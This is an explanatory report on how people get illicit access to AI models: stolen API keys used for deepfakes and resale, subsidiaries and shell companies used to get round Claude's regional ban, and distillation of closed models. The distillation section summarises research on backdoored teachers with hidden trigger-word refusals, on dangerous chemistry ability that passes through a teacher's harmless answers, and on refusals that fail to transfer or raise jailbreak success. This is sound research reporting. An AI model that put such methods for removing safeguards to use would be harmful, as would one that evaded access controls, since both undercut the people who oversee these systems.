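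Microsoft based a trademark claim on a label that Azure attaches to generated images. The label named Microsoft as the source, so the company argued that people might associate Microsoft with the deepfakes. It also sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law first aimed at organised crime, treating the toolmakers, sellers and four of the users as a single enterprise and asking for triple damages. The remaining claims, under Virginia law, were for interfering with Microsoft's computers and with its customers' contracts.

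All seven claims concern harm to Microsoft's property, business or contracts. The people shown in the images were not parties to the case, and any damages would go to Microsoft.

### What the lawsuit stopped, and what it could not reach

Microsoft had cut off the stolen keys three months before it sued. It replaced 379 of them and notified the customers, which, according to the complaint, ended the misuse of those credentials in September 2024. Cancelling a key is quick and doesn't require a court order, but Microsoft told the court that the people who had used the keys would probably start again if they got more.

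The lawsuit targeted the people and their infrastructure. It led to the seizure of an important website and the removal of a code repository from GitHub, as TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reported. It also produced the evidence that identified the people behind the aliases. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations against cybercrime, claims that the action cut off the group's income, but nobody outside Microsoft appears to have measured this.

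Microsoft alleged that Yuen had also adapted Storm-2139's proxy for Google's cloud and had what looked like stolen Google keys, which only Google or its customers could cancel. Users still had the images they had already made, and anyone who had copied the software could run it elsewhere.

Punishing the defendants takes longer. For Storm-2139, the list of operations, which runs to June 2026, includes the seizure but no arrest, conviction or award of damages. It does include arrests or prison sentences in the cases of two phishing services that Microsoft disrupted at around the same time. Microsoft seized the websites of Fake ONNX in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. Arrests in Nigeria linked to the other service, RaccoonO365, came three months after the seizure of its websites. The sentences and arrests depended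 on authorities in the suspects' own countries. Britain might well cooperate over Storm-2139, but Iran is much less likely to.

As of late 2026, Microsoft does not seem to have announced a final judgment in the Virginia case. If it won damages, it would still have to collect them from people in several countries. Prosecutors may still be conducting criminal investigations that have not been made public.

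### How common the theft has become

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking, after the large language models that thieves now mostly want to use. Nobody has a reliable count of stolen AI keys. Each published figure covers attempts to find access, stolen credentials in circulation, or the bills of victims who asked for help, so the figures can't be added together.

The largest number comes from Pillar Security, which recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 in a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* gives an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording. These sessions were attempts to find AI systems that their owners had left exposed. One automated program can make thousands of attempts, so the total is weak evidence of how many thieves or victims there were. Many of the targets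 were also unprotected, so attackers could use them without a stolen key.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls the campaign the first such trade with a clear marketplace and an identified operator. That claim is questionable, because Microsoft had described paid tiers and named suspected sellers a year earlier. The marketplace sold access at 40 to 60 percent below list price, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Chinese transfer stations usually charge less, even though many of them pay for their accounts. A thief with almost no costs can charge whatever buyers will pay, so a modest discount doesn't show that access is legitimate.

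Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines a single collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of session tokens that still worked. A session token keeps a user signed in to a website, so a thief who has one can get past the login checks, much as with a stolen API key. The collection shows that such credentials are easy to obtain, but it can't be used to estimate what share of AI users have had theirs stolen.

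Evidence about costs comes from companies that investigate break-ins. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which thieves ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report with the company's Mandiant investigators, describes losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports that the worst of Google's cases involved more than $100,000 in one day and as much as $1 million in total. A headline in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* gives the time as "minutes" instead of a day. These losses are probably not typical, because a business that loses $500 is unlikely to hire investigators, and both Google and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the problem.

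Unit 42's cases also help explain the supply of cheap access in China. In some of them, the team linked huge numbers of requests made with stolen keys to servers running new-api, one of the standard programs for transfer stations. Thieves had begun using exposed credentials in a station within minutes. This is direct evidence that some stations run on stolen keys, but it doesn't show how many do. Google's investigators suspect that Jet Night, which sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, also runs on stolen keys. The source of the access is unknown for other cheap resellers, such as those in ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*.

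A sudden jump in the bill is often the victim's first warning. It can come late, because many providers set no limit on use and add up the charges only at the end of a billing period. Unit 42 recommends spending limits and alerts for sharp departures from normal use. Its investigators have seen little success in recovering the money.

Cloud bills would have been less useful for detecting Storm-2139, which Microsoft discovered through the content of the images. If the group had spread 2,500 acts evenly over 379 keys, each victim would have paid for about seven. The real total was probably higher and the spread less even, but the charge for a few dozen images would still be hard to spot in a large company's cloud spending. Spending alerts are better at catching a transfer station with thousands of customers than one person making deepfakes.

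Thieves have also found more expensive uses for the keys. In October 2026 the security company Bitsight reported that stolen keys were powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). Buyers can search for weaknesses in other companies' systems while the owner of the stolen key pays for the computing. Bitsight also found a 67 percent rise in criminals' discussion of AI agents, which measures interest rather than thefts.

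## Accounts held through subsidiaries and shell companies

A Chinese company with a foreign subsidiary can open a genuine account through the subsidiary, without using a transfer station or a stolen key. Before September 2025, Anthropic's restrictions depended mainly on where a customer was based, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could sign up as a Singaporean business. The Decoder, a German technology news site, reported, citing the Financial Times, that Chinese groups were using a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to obtain American technology.

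### Anthropic's ownership rule

The rule Anthropic announced on 4 September 2025 combines a majority-ownership test with a broader ban on organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction. Anthropic can therefore refuse a customer below the 50 percent threshold, but its announcement doesn't explain what else counts as control or how to calculate an indirect stake. The majority-ownership test covers only stakes held by companies, so a Singapore firm owned by one Chinese citizen would break the rule only if Anthropic regarded that as control from China.

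A lawyer quoted by RTÉ called the ban the first of its kind and expected it to have a modest commercial effect. Ten months later, Anthropic said it was still the only frontier AI company that refused to sell to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, in a statement printed in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). If so, a subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can buy a comparable model from an American competitor, and the rule protects Claude much more than it protects the American lead in AI.

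Anthropic made that statement in response to a Financial Times article of early July 2026 about how Chinese companies get around the ban. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), Anthropic had begun checking signals such as the time zone on users' computers and was targeting transfer stations. Singapore keeps the same time as Beijing, so the hour alone would not expose a Chinese office using a Singapore subsidiary's account.

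The days on which an account is used can also suggest where a company's staff are. In September the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported in *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* ("Exclusive: AWS and Microsoft China face a wave of Claude account bans") that a Singapore account had lost access because of its use the previous Sunday, which was a working day in China to make up for the Mid-Autumn Festival holiday. But a Singapore firm with Singaporean owners could produce the same pattern if it employed a few programmers in Shanghai.

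Anthropic revised its terms again in the autumn. The new policy took effect on 12 November, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) ("US company bans Russian, Chinese and other companies from using Claude") that the terms exclude any organisation registered or headquartered outside the supported countries, along with all its staff, wherever they are. A Chinese company therefore can't get around the ban by having its employees use Claude from Singapore. But if it registers a new company there, that company passes the registration test, and Anthropic has to rely on the ownership rule to exclude it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) confirms that the policy still bars overseas companies controlled from unsupported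 areas.

Anthropic depends heavily on information from customers to enforce the rule. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and use of the service. Anthropic can suspend an account without proof if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the regional policy, but it still needs some reason for suspicion when the customer's paperwork is in order.

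### Counting ownership through two layers

Suppose a company headquartered in China owns 60 percent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Unrelated investors from supported countries own the other 40 percent of the Dubai and Singapore companies. The Singapore firm applies for a Claude account.

One way to count the Chinese company's stake is to multiply along the chain. Sixty percent of 60 percent is 36 percent, so the Singapore firm is below the threshold and can have its account. The other way is to check whether each owner in the chain has a majority. The Chinese company has a majority of the Dubai company and can normally decide how it votes its shares, so the Dubai company's whole 60 percent stake counts as Chinese. On that basis, Anthropic should refuse the account.

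Multiplying can also be the stricter method. Suppose instead that the Chinese company owns 45 percent of the Dubai company and 20 percent of the Singapore firm, and that the Dubai company owns the other 80 percent of the Singapore firm. Multiplying gives the Chinese company 36 percent through Dubai plus the 20 percent it holds directly, or 56 percent, which is over the threshold. Under the majority method, the Dubai company no longer counts as Chinese, so only the direct 20 percent counts.

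Multiplication measures roughly how much of the firm's profit could reach the Chinese company, while the majority method better measures whose instructions the firm will follow. Anthropic says it worries that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to act, so the majority method suits its purpose better. But that method would miss the second structure unless Anthropic used the general part of its rule.

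A direct stake of 49 percent is below the ownership threshold under both methods. The Chinese company might still run the firm, because the holder of the other 51 percent has agreed to follow its voting instructions or because the firm depends on the Chinese company's loans and engineers. Anthropic could treat this as control, but it would first have to learn of any private agreement. A 50-50 joint venture also does not meet the numerical test, which requires more than half.

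A nominee holds shares in their own name on behalf of someone else. If a Singaporean nominee holds all the shares in the firm, its official records may show a local owner even though the Chinese company receives the profits and gives the orders. Unlike the 49 percent stake, this arrangement breaks the numerical rule, but the provider has no easy way to discover it. Investigators have had similar trouble establishing who was behind Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of AI chips.

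### How the Treasury and Commerce Department count owners

The US Treasury has dealt with this problem for longer. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions, publishes a list of people and companies with whom Americans generally may not do business. Under its 50 percent rule, the same ban covers any company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more. The office has added owners' stakes together since 2014, so two sanctioned people with 25 percent each are enough to trigger the ban. For indirect stakes it uses the majority method, but also counts a stake of exactly half. If the Chinese company in the example were on the list, the ban would cover the Singapore firm in the first structure but not in the second. The rule considers only ownership, so a sanctioned person who controls a company without owning half of it does not trigger it, although the office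 advises caution in dealing with such companies.

The Commerce Department long treated subsidiaries of companies on its Entity List as separate businesses. An exporter that needed a licence to sell to a listed company could often sell to its unlisted subsidiary without one, unless another restriction applied. Officials therefore had to keep adding names to the list as new companies appeared, as they also did with the trading firms set up to supply Russia after 2022.

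The department's Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least half. It follows the Treasury's method and also combines the stakes of owners on different lists. If a company on the Entity List owned 30 percent of a firm, and a company on the department's separate list of military end users owned 20 percent, the rule would cover the firm. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must determine the size of the stake or apply for a licence, which gives exporters a reason to look into smaller stakes too.

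The rule was in force for only about six weeks before the department suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. Shortly before that year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no policy reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. Unless the department acts again, the rule will return in January 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary does not need a licence merely because of its owner.

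The department used a different test in a November 2026 rule on data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to companies that are headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is. This test avoids much of the work of calculating ownership shares when a company has a clear ultimate parent, but it is less helpful for a firm with several Chinese minority shareholders and no obvious parent.

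Anthropic's rule takes more research to apply than the Treasury's. A bank applying the Treasury's rule compares a customer's owners with a published list of names. There is no list of every company headquartered in an unsupported region, so Anthropic has to find out where each large shareholder is based, and then where that shareholder's owners are based.

### How easily an owner can stay hidden

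In *Global Shell Games* (2014), political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe an experiment testing how hard it is to set up a company whose real owner nobody can trace. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. They asked for a new company and as much confidentiality as possible. International standards require such firms to establish who the real owner is, so the researchers checked whether the firms asked for certified identity documents.

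About half of the firms outside the United States replied to a standard request. In 48 percent of replies across the whole experiment, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents.

Untraceable companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich countries, contrary to what most people would expect. On average, a customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich ones, counting unanswered emails as failures. Firms in the United States were among the least strict. Rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to tighten their checks, which may explain part of the difference.

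The researchers also varied the wording of the emails at random. Telling firms about the international rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money for confidentiality made them noticeably less likely to ask for certified documents.

The experiment took place more than a decade ago. The researchers did not buy the companies, so some firms might still have asked for documents before completing a sale. An anonymous company also needs a way to pay, and a bank may ask questions that the incorporation firm did not. But a customer needs only one careless firm, so a country's good average compliance offers limited protection.

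### Ownership registers

Governments have since tried to make owners easier to find. In 2016, Britain opened a public register of the people who own more than 25 percent of a company or otherwise control it. At first, officials did little to check the entries. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the register by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. More than 335,000 companies declared that they had no owner who met the definition. Some of those declarations would have been true, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above 25 percent.

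Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and registered owners in November 2025. The checks should remove infants from the register, but a nominee with a valid passport can still pass because the checks don't verify who really owns the shares.

Public access has also narrowed in the European Union. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, a requirement to open ownership registers to everyone. Journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still seek access, but a company that wants to check thousands of customers can no longer rely on open access to every register.

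In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to start reporting their owners to the Treasury in 2024, and officials expected reports from about 32 million. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state must still report, and they need not report American owners. A Chinese company that sets up a shell company in Delaware therefore has nothing to file under this law. The reports were never public, so Anthropic could not have searched them anyway.

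An AI provider can instead ask the customer for a chart of its owners, as US banks have had to do for many business customers since 2018. If the provider later learns that the customer lied, it has a clear reason to close the account. But a customer determined to hide its owner will supply a chart that names a nominee in the owner's place.

### The few public cases

The Financial Times article of July 2026 provides the best public evidence that Chinese companies have reached Claude through affiliates. Citing people familiar with the matter, it named Ant Financial, the Chinese payments group, as one of these companies. According to Free Press Journal, Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. The Financial Times also found that some companies, which the published summaries do not name, had used Claude through foreign subsidiaries on cloud services including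 Microsoft's Azure. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not break American or Chinese law.

Ant's business in Singapore is publicly known. If the account was in the Singapore entity's name, Anthropic could have connected it to Ant without uncovering a nominee or an anonymous shell company. The case is therefore better evidence of weak checks or enforcement than of skilful concealment. For access through Azure, enforcement also depends partly on Microsoft's checks.

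The same coverage mentions other Chinese companies that do not fit this pattern. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks that disguised their location, according to five employees cited in now 財經's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* ("Anthropic reportedly steps up blocking to stop Chinese companies using Claude by detours"). The employees said the company did not itself help them get access. An ownership check would not find those accounts, because they belonged to individuals, but identity and location checks might. That same month, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at work, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). The ban suggests that some employees had been using it, but not that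 they did so through a subsidiary.

There is even less evidence about shell companies in the strict sense. The resellers said to have signed enterprise agreements through newly formed companies have not been named, nor has the Singapore account that Leiphone described. Anthropic named no one when it announced the rule in 2025. Ant is the only company named in this coverage as having used an affiliate's accounts. Others have probably done the same, since the method is cheap and the Financial Times heard of several, but nobody has published enough to estimate how many.

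*Claude封号简史* ("A brief history of Claude account bans") (袁, 2026) cites Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing as showing that customers later found in breach of its policies or terms accounted for about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of roughly $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. 袁 assumes that Chinese users contributed a considerable part of this, but the total covers breaches of every kind, and the article does not say how much came from companies with hidden or disqualified owners. The total does show that enforcement can be expensive for Anthropic, because a subsidiary with a corporate account is often a good customer until Anthropic closes the account.

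## What distillation transfers from one model to another

A developer who distils Claude through a foreign subsidiary or a transfer station gets only the text Claude outputs. In experiments, distillation has passed on reasoning skills cheaply, and dangerous knowledge without the teacher model's refusals. It is much harder to measure how much distillation has helped the leading Chinese models.

### Training on a teacher's answers

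The developer needs a student model that can already write and a set of questions about the skill it wants to improve, such as fixing bugs. It collects the teacher's answers to these questions, discards any that are wrong or garbled, and adjusts the student's parameters to make the student more likely to give the remaining answers.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Training on the teacher's text minimises this quantity:

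$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $x_i$ is the $i$-th question, and $T_i$ is the length of the teacher's answer in tokens. The teacher's token at position $t$ is $y_{i,t}$, and the tokens before it are $y_{i,<t}$. The student's parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far.

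Suppose the teacher wrote "the bug is in the loop", and the student gives "loop" a probability of 0.1. The penalty for that token is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. The student uses the same parameters for every question, so some of the improvement carries over to bugs that the teacher was never given.

The method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015 uses more information. The student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible token, including the ones it did not pick:

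$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{v\in V} q(v\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, $v$ is one token in it, and $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token. The total is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In the example, the teacher might have given "loop" 60 percent and "index" 30 percent. The text contains only "loop", but the full probabilities show that "index" was also a reasonable guess. A developer with only the text would need to ask the same question many times to learn this.

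Commercial APIs usually return only text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so anyone distilling a closed model normally has to train on its text output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that calling this "distillation" stretches the term's original meaning.

A student model can often learn from a teacher's text alone, without access to its full output probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small teachers on ARC-Challenge, a school science quiz, and then distilled them using unrelated questions. On quiz questions that the teachers had not trained on, the students' average score rose from 72.7 percent to 75.9 percent when they learned from text and to 75.2 percent when they learned from full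 probabilities. These gains were small, and nearly all came from one family of models.

The researchers also gave teachers a hidden behaviour by training them to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused only about 1 percent of such requests on average, but students that learned from the full probabilities refused 57.5 percent. Without the trigger, the teacher's text looks ordinary, so the student learns little about the hidden behaviour from it.

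### Four uses of a teacher

CNAS lists four ways in which a developer can use a stronger model, and only two of them involve copying what it writes.

One use of distillation is to generate training examples, such as worked solutions or programs that are not on the public internet. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, says typical collections contain around a million prompts. He adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

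A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, and *DistillGuard* (2026) shows how much these can matter. Before distillation, the student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 68.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard maths test. It solved 67.8 percent after training on a larger Qwen model's full solutions, but only 31.4 percent after training on the answers alone, probably because it had learned to answer without working the problem out. Many American developers now hide their models' reasoning for fear of distillation.

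In data cleaning, the developer asks the teacher which items in an already collected dataset are duplicates, mistaken or badly explained, then trains the student on the rest. The student benefits from the teacher's ability to spot subtle errors, even if it never sees a sentence the teacher wrote.

The remaining use is grading. The student attempts a problem, the teacher marks the attempt, and the developer uses the marks for reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. The aim is to raise the student's average grade:

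$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is an attempt written by the student itself, and $r(x,y)$ is the grade for that attempt. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the attempts the student might make.

Suppose the student tries to fix a bug eight times, and the teacher passes two attempts and fails six. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average grade is 0.25. A simple training method subtracts this average from each grade, which gives passing attempts a weight of 0.75 and failing attempts a weight of −0.25. It then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. The student could already fix the bug occasionally, and it learns from the teacher's grades which of its own attempts to repeat, without copying any of the teacher's text.

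If all eight attempts fail, they get the same grade, and the student learns nothing about which was better. Developers therefore often train the student on examples first, so that it succeeds at least some of the time. Grading also requires many attempts, because a pass or fail contains much less information than a complete solution.

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that people can ask a teacher model to explain how it graded an answer. The explanation can give a student model reasoning to copy, in addition to the grade.

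CNAS and Lambert disagree about the value of grading by a top American model. CNAS argues that only a very capable model can judge difficult work, such as converting an entire codebase to another programming language. Lambert thinks that such grading adds little and that using the strongest models for it would cost too much.

What distillation transfers depends partly on the task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, lists roughly 80,000 maths, programming, science and logic problems for reinforcement learning. A program could check these by comparing answers or running tests, so DeepSeek did not need an American model to mark them. Another 66,000 prompts concerned helpfulness and harmlessness, which are harder to check automatically. An outside grader is likely to be most useful for prompts like these, and for long projects where passing a few tests does not show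 that the result is good.

Some developers combine grading with the full-probability method. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token, which provides far more information than a single grade. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes this in recent models including GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developers used their own teachers. The method is harder to use with a closed model, but researchers are starting to find substitutes. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student consulted a closed teacher during long tasks and was then trained using scores for its own attempts. It reached 59.8 on the study's main test, compared with 55.4 when it imitated the teacher's responses.

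### How much students gain

Early experiments suggested that student models learned mostly the teacher's style and little of its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered well.

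Base models have since become much stronger, and developers now train on long reasoning traces as well as short chat answers. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions created a model called s1-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, or from 8 problems to 15. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 49 to 56.6 percent. Making the model think for longer raised the scores further, but that gain came from how the researchers ran the model.

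A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result as evidence that the reasoning ability was already latent in the base model. If so, the teacher's examples mainly trained the student to use ability it already had. This would also explain why a similar method gave disappointing results in 2023, when student models had less latent ability.

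The effect of a small set of examples depends on the student model. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's models, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. The model's score rose from 33.8 to 41.9 percent on GPQA Diamond but did not improve on AIME. The scores on MATH-500 were as follows.

| Experiment | Student | Training material | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
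| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 reasoning traces | 84.0 | 92.6 |
| *R1dacted* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 reasoning examples | 77.0 | 84.6 |
| *DistillGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Solutions from Qwen3-14B | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| *DistillGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same, without the reasoning | 68.4 | 31.4 |

The same 7B model has two different starting scores because the researchers tested it differently, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

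DeepSeek used far more data, about 800,000 examples generated with R1, to train six small models that it released in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6 percent on AIME and 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 79.8 and 71.5 percent for R1. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 and 33.8 percent. Epoch AI says in a footnote that DeepSeek used full probabilities for these models, but DeepSeek says it fine-tuned them on generated examples.

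Those scores show how close the students came to R1, but not how much they gained from distillation. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone, and that version scored 47 percent on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled one. For a model of this size, learning from R1's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

Epoch AI tried to convert such gains into savings in computing power. For the models distilled from R1, it estimated that distillation was equivalent to several times the original training computation on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH. The large difference between the tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability. From broader evidence, including OpenAI's "mini" models, Epoch AI guessed that distillation could reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably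 not by enough to offset having a tenth of a competitor's computing power, though it called the evidence patchy.

A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites findings that small models can struggle to learn from the reasoning traces of stronger models, even when those traces are correct. A stronger model may skip steps that a weaker student needs. Lambert reports that the teams behind two leading open collections of reasoning data had difficulty switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model often worked better. A Chinese developer could therefore sometimes do just as well with an open-weight model, which nobody can block, as with the newest Claude model.

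Distillation helps most when a developer is new to a skill. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that a developer without its own training process for a skill can gain a lot by quickly distilling from the leader, while one that already has a good process gains less. Similarly, in *DistillGuard*, a student model that was already fairly good at maths learned almost nothing from a larger model of the same family.

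### Dangerous ability from harmless answers

A provider can train its model to refuse dangerous questions, but a student model trained on its answers to harmless ones may still gain dangerous capabilities. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this for chemical weapons in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main teacher model.

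The researchers asked Claude ordinary chemistry questions, removed anything closely related to weapons, and trained open-weight models on the answers. They chose versions that others had already modified not to refuse requests, so any improvement came from greater ability rather than fewer refusals.

Each student was scored by how much of the gap between the original open-weight model and an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet its training had closed. If the original model scored 1 and Claude scored 2, a student scoring 1.4 would have closed 40 percent of the gap. The best student, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, closed about 39 percent. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers improved the student little or made it worse.

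Answers from a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, closed more of the same gap (71 percent), still measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Answers about other sciences helped much less, even though Claude wrote them in a similar style. Biology answers closed 17 percent of the gap, for example, compared with 34 percent for answers about the most closely related chemistry in that test. These students had therefore learned more than a writing style, unlike the students of 2023.

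Refusals still cut the gain by about a third. A student that the researchers trained directly on harmful material closed 51 percent of the gap, compared with 34 percent for one trained on harmless answers from the same teacher.

The tests covered only eight tasks in one field, and nobody tried the students' instructions in a laboratory. An AI judge scored the answers by comparing them with other models' answers. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 88 percent of comparisons, but it caught only about half of the deliberately planted mistakes. In chemistry, one mistake can make a whole procedure useless. The study is good evidence that the students improved, but closing 39 percent of the gap does not mean they gained 39 percent of the ability to make a weapon.

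### Whether a student inherits refusals

Anthropic has argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. Most experiments support this when the training data contains no refusals, although many studied political censorship rather than requests for dangerous help.

*R1dacted* tested DeepSeek's six distilled models on 10,030 questions about Chinese politics and related subjects that R1 had dodged or refused to answer. Each model dodged or refused at most 0.3 percent of them. The researchers then added 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a new student model on the combined set. It censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the added replies had little effect on its maths and science scores. A developer could probably teach safety refusals with similarly few examples, but would have to choose to include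 them.

A more recent test gave a similar result. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the student answered questions the teacher had evaded, on subjects such as Uyghur detention camps. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the company tested only one pair of models and did not examine general safety refusals. CTGT also builds distilled models for customers, so it has an interest in showing that these models are free of censorship.

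Less visible attitudes can pass to the student even when refusals do not. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a student could pick up its teacher's fondness for owls from lists of numbers alone. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) looked for a similar effect in ordinary science answers. Tang and Yen trained one teacher to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them, then had both answer the same science questions. In later tests, a Qwen student trained on the cautious teacher's answers avoided harm in 59 percent of scenarios, compared with 31 percent for a student trained on the other teacher's answers.

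Tang and Yen found that this difference did not extend reliably to refusals, with no consistent pattern on two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. A student might therefore become more cautious when it runs a business but no more likely to refuse a request for malware. The effect was also much weaker with a different family of teachers.

Even training a model on refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make three models safer by training them on a teacher model's refusals. The training raised the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Training on only simple refusals made two of the three models safer than they had been at the start, but all three still lost some reasoning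 ability.

A student model can look safe because it has copied how its teacher discusses dangerous requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the opening sentence of the reasoning heavily influenced whether one student distilled from R1 refused. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that distillation may have taught the student to imitate deliberation without fully deliberating, though they did not test that explanation separately.

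Most students already refuse some requests because of their earlier training, and distillation does not necessarily remove this behavior. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1's students correctly identified risky content 74 percent of the time, about two percentage points below the models they started from. Further safety training raised the figure to 83 percent. A distilled model's safety thus depends largely on what its own developer does before and after distillation.

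### Why nobody has measured the effect at full scale

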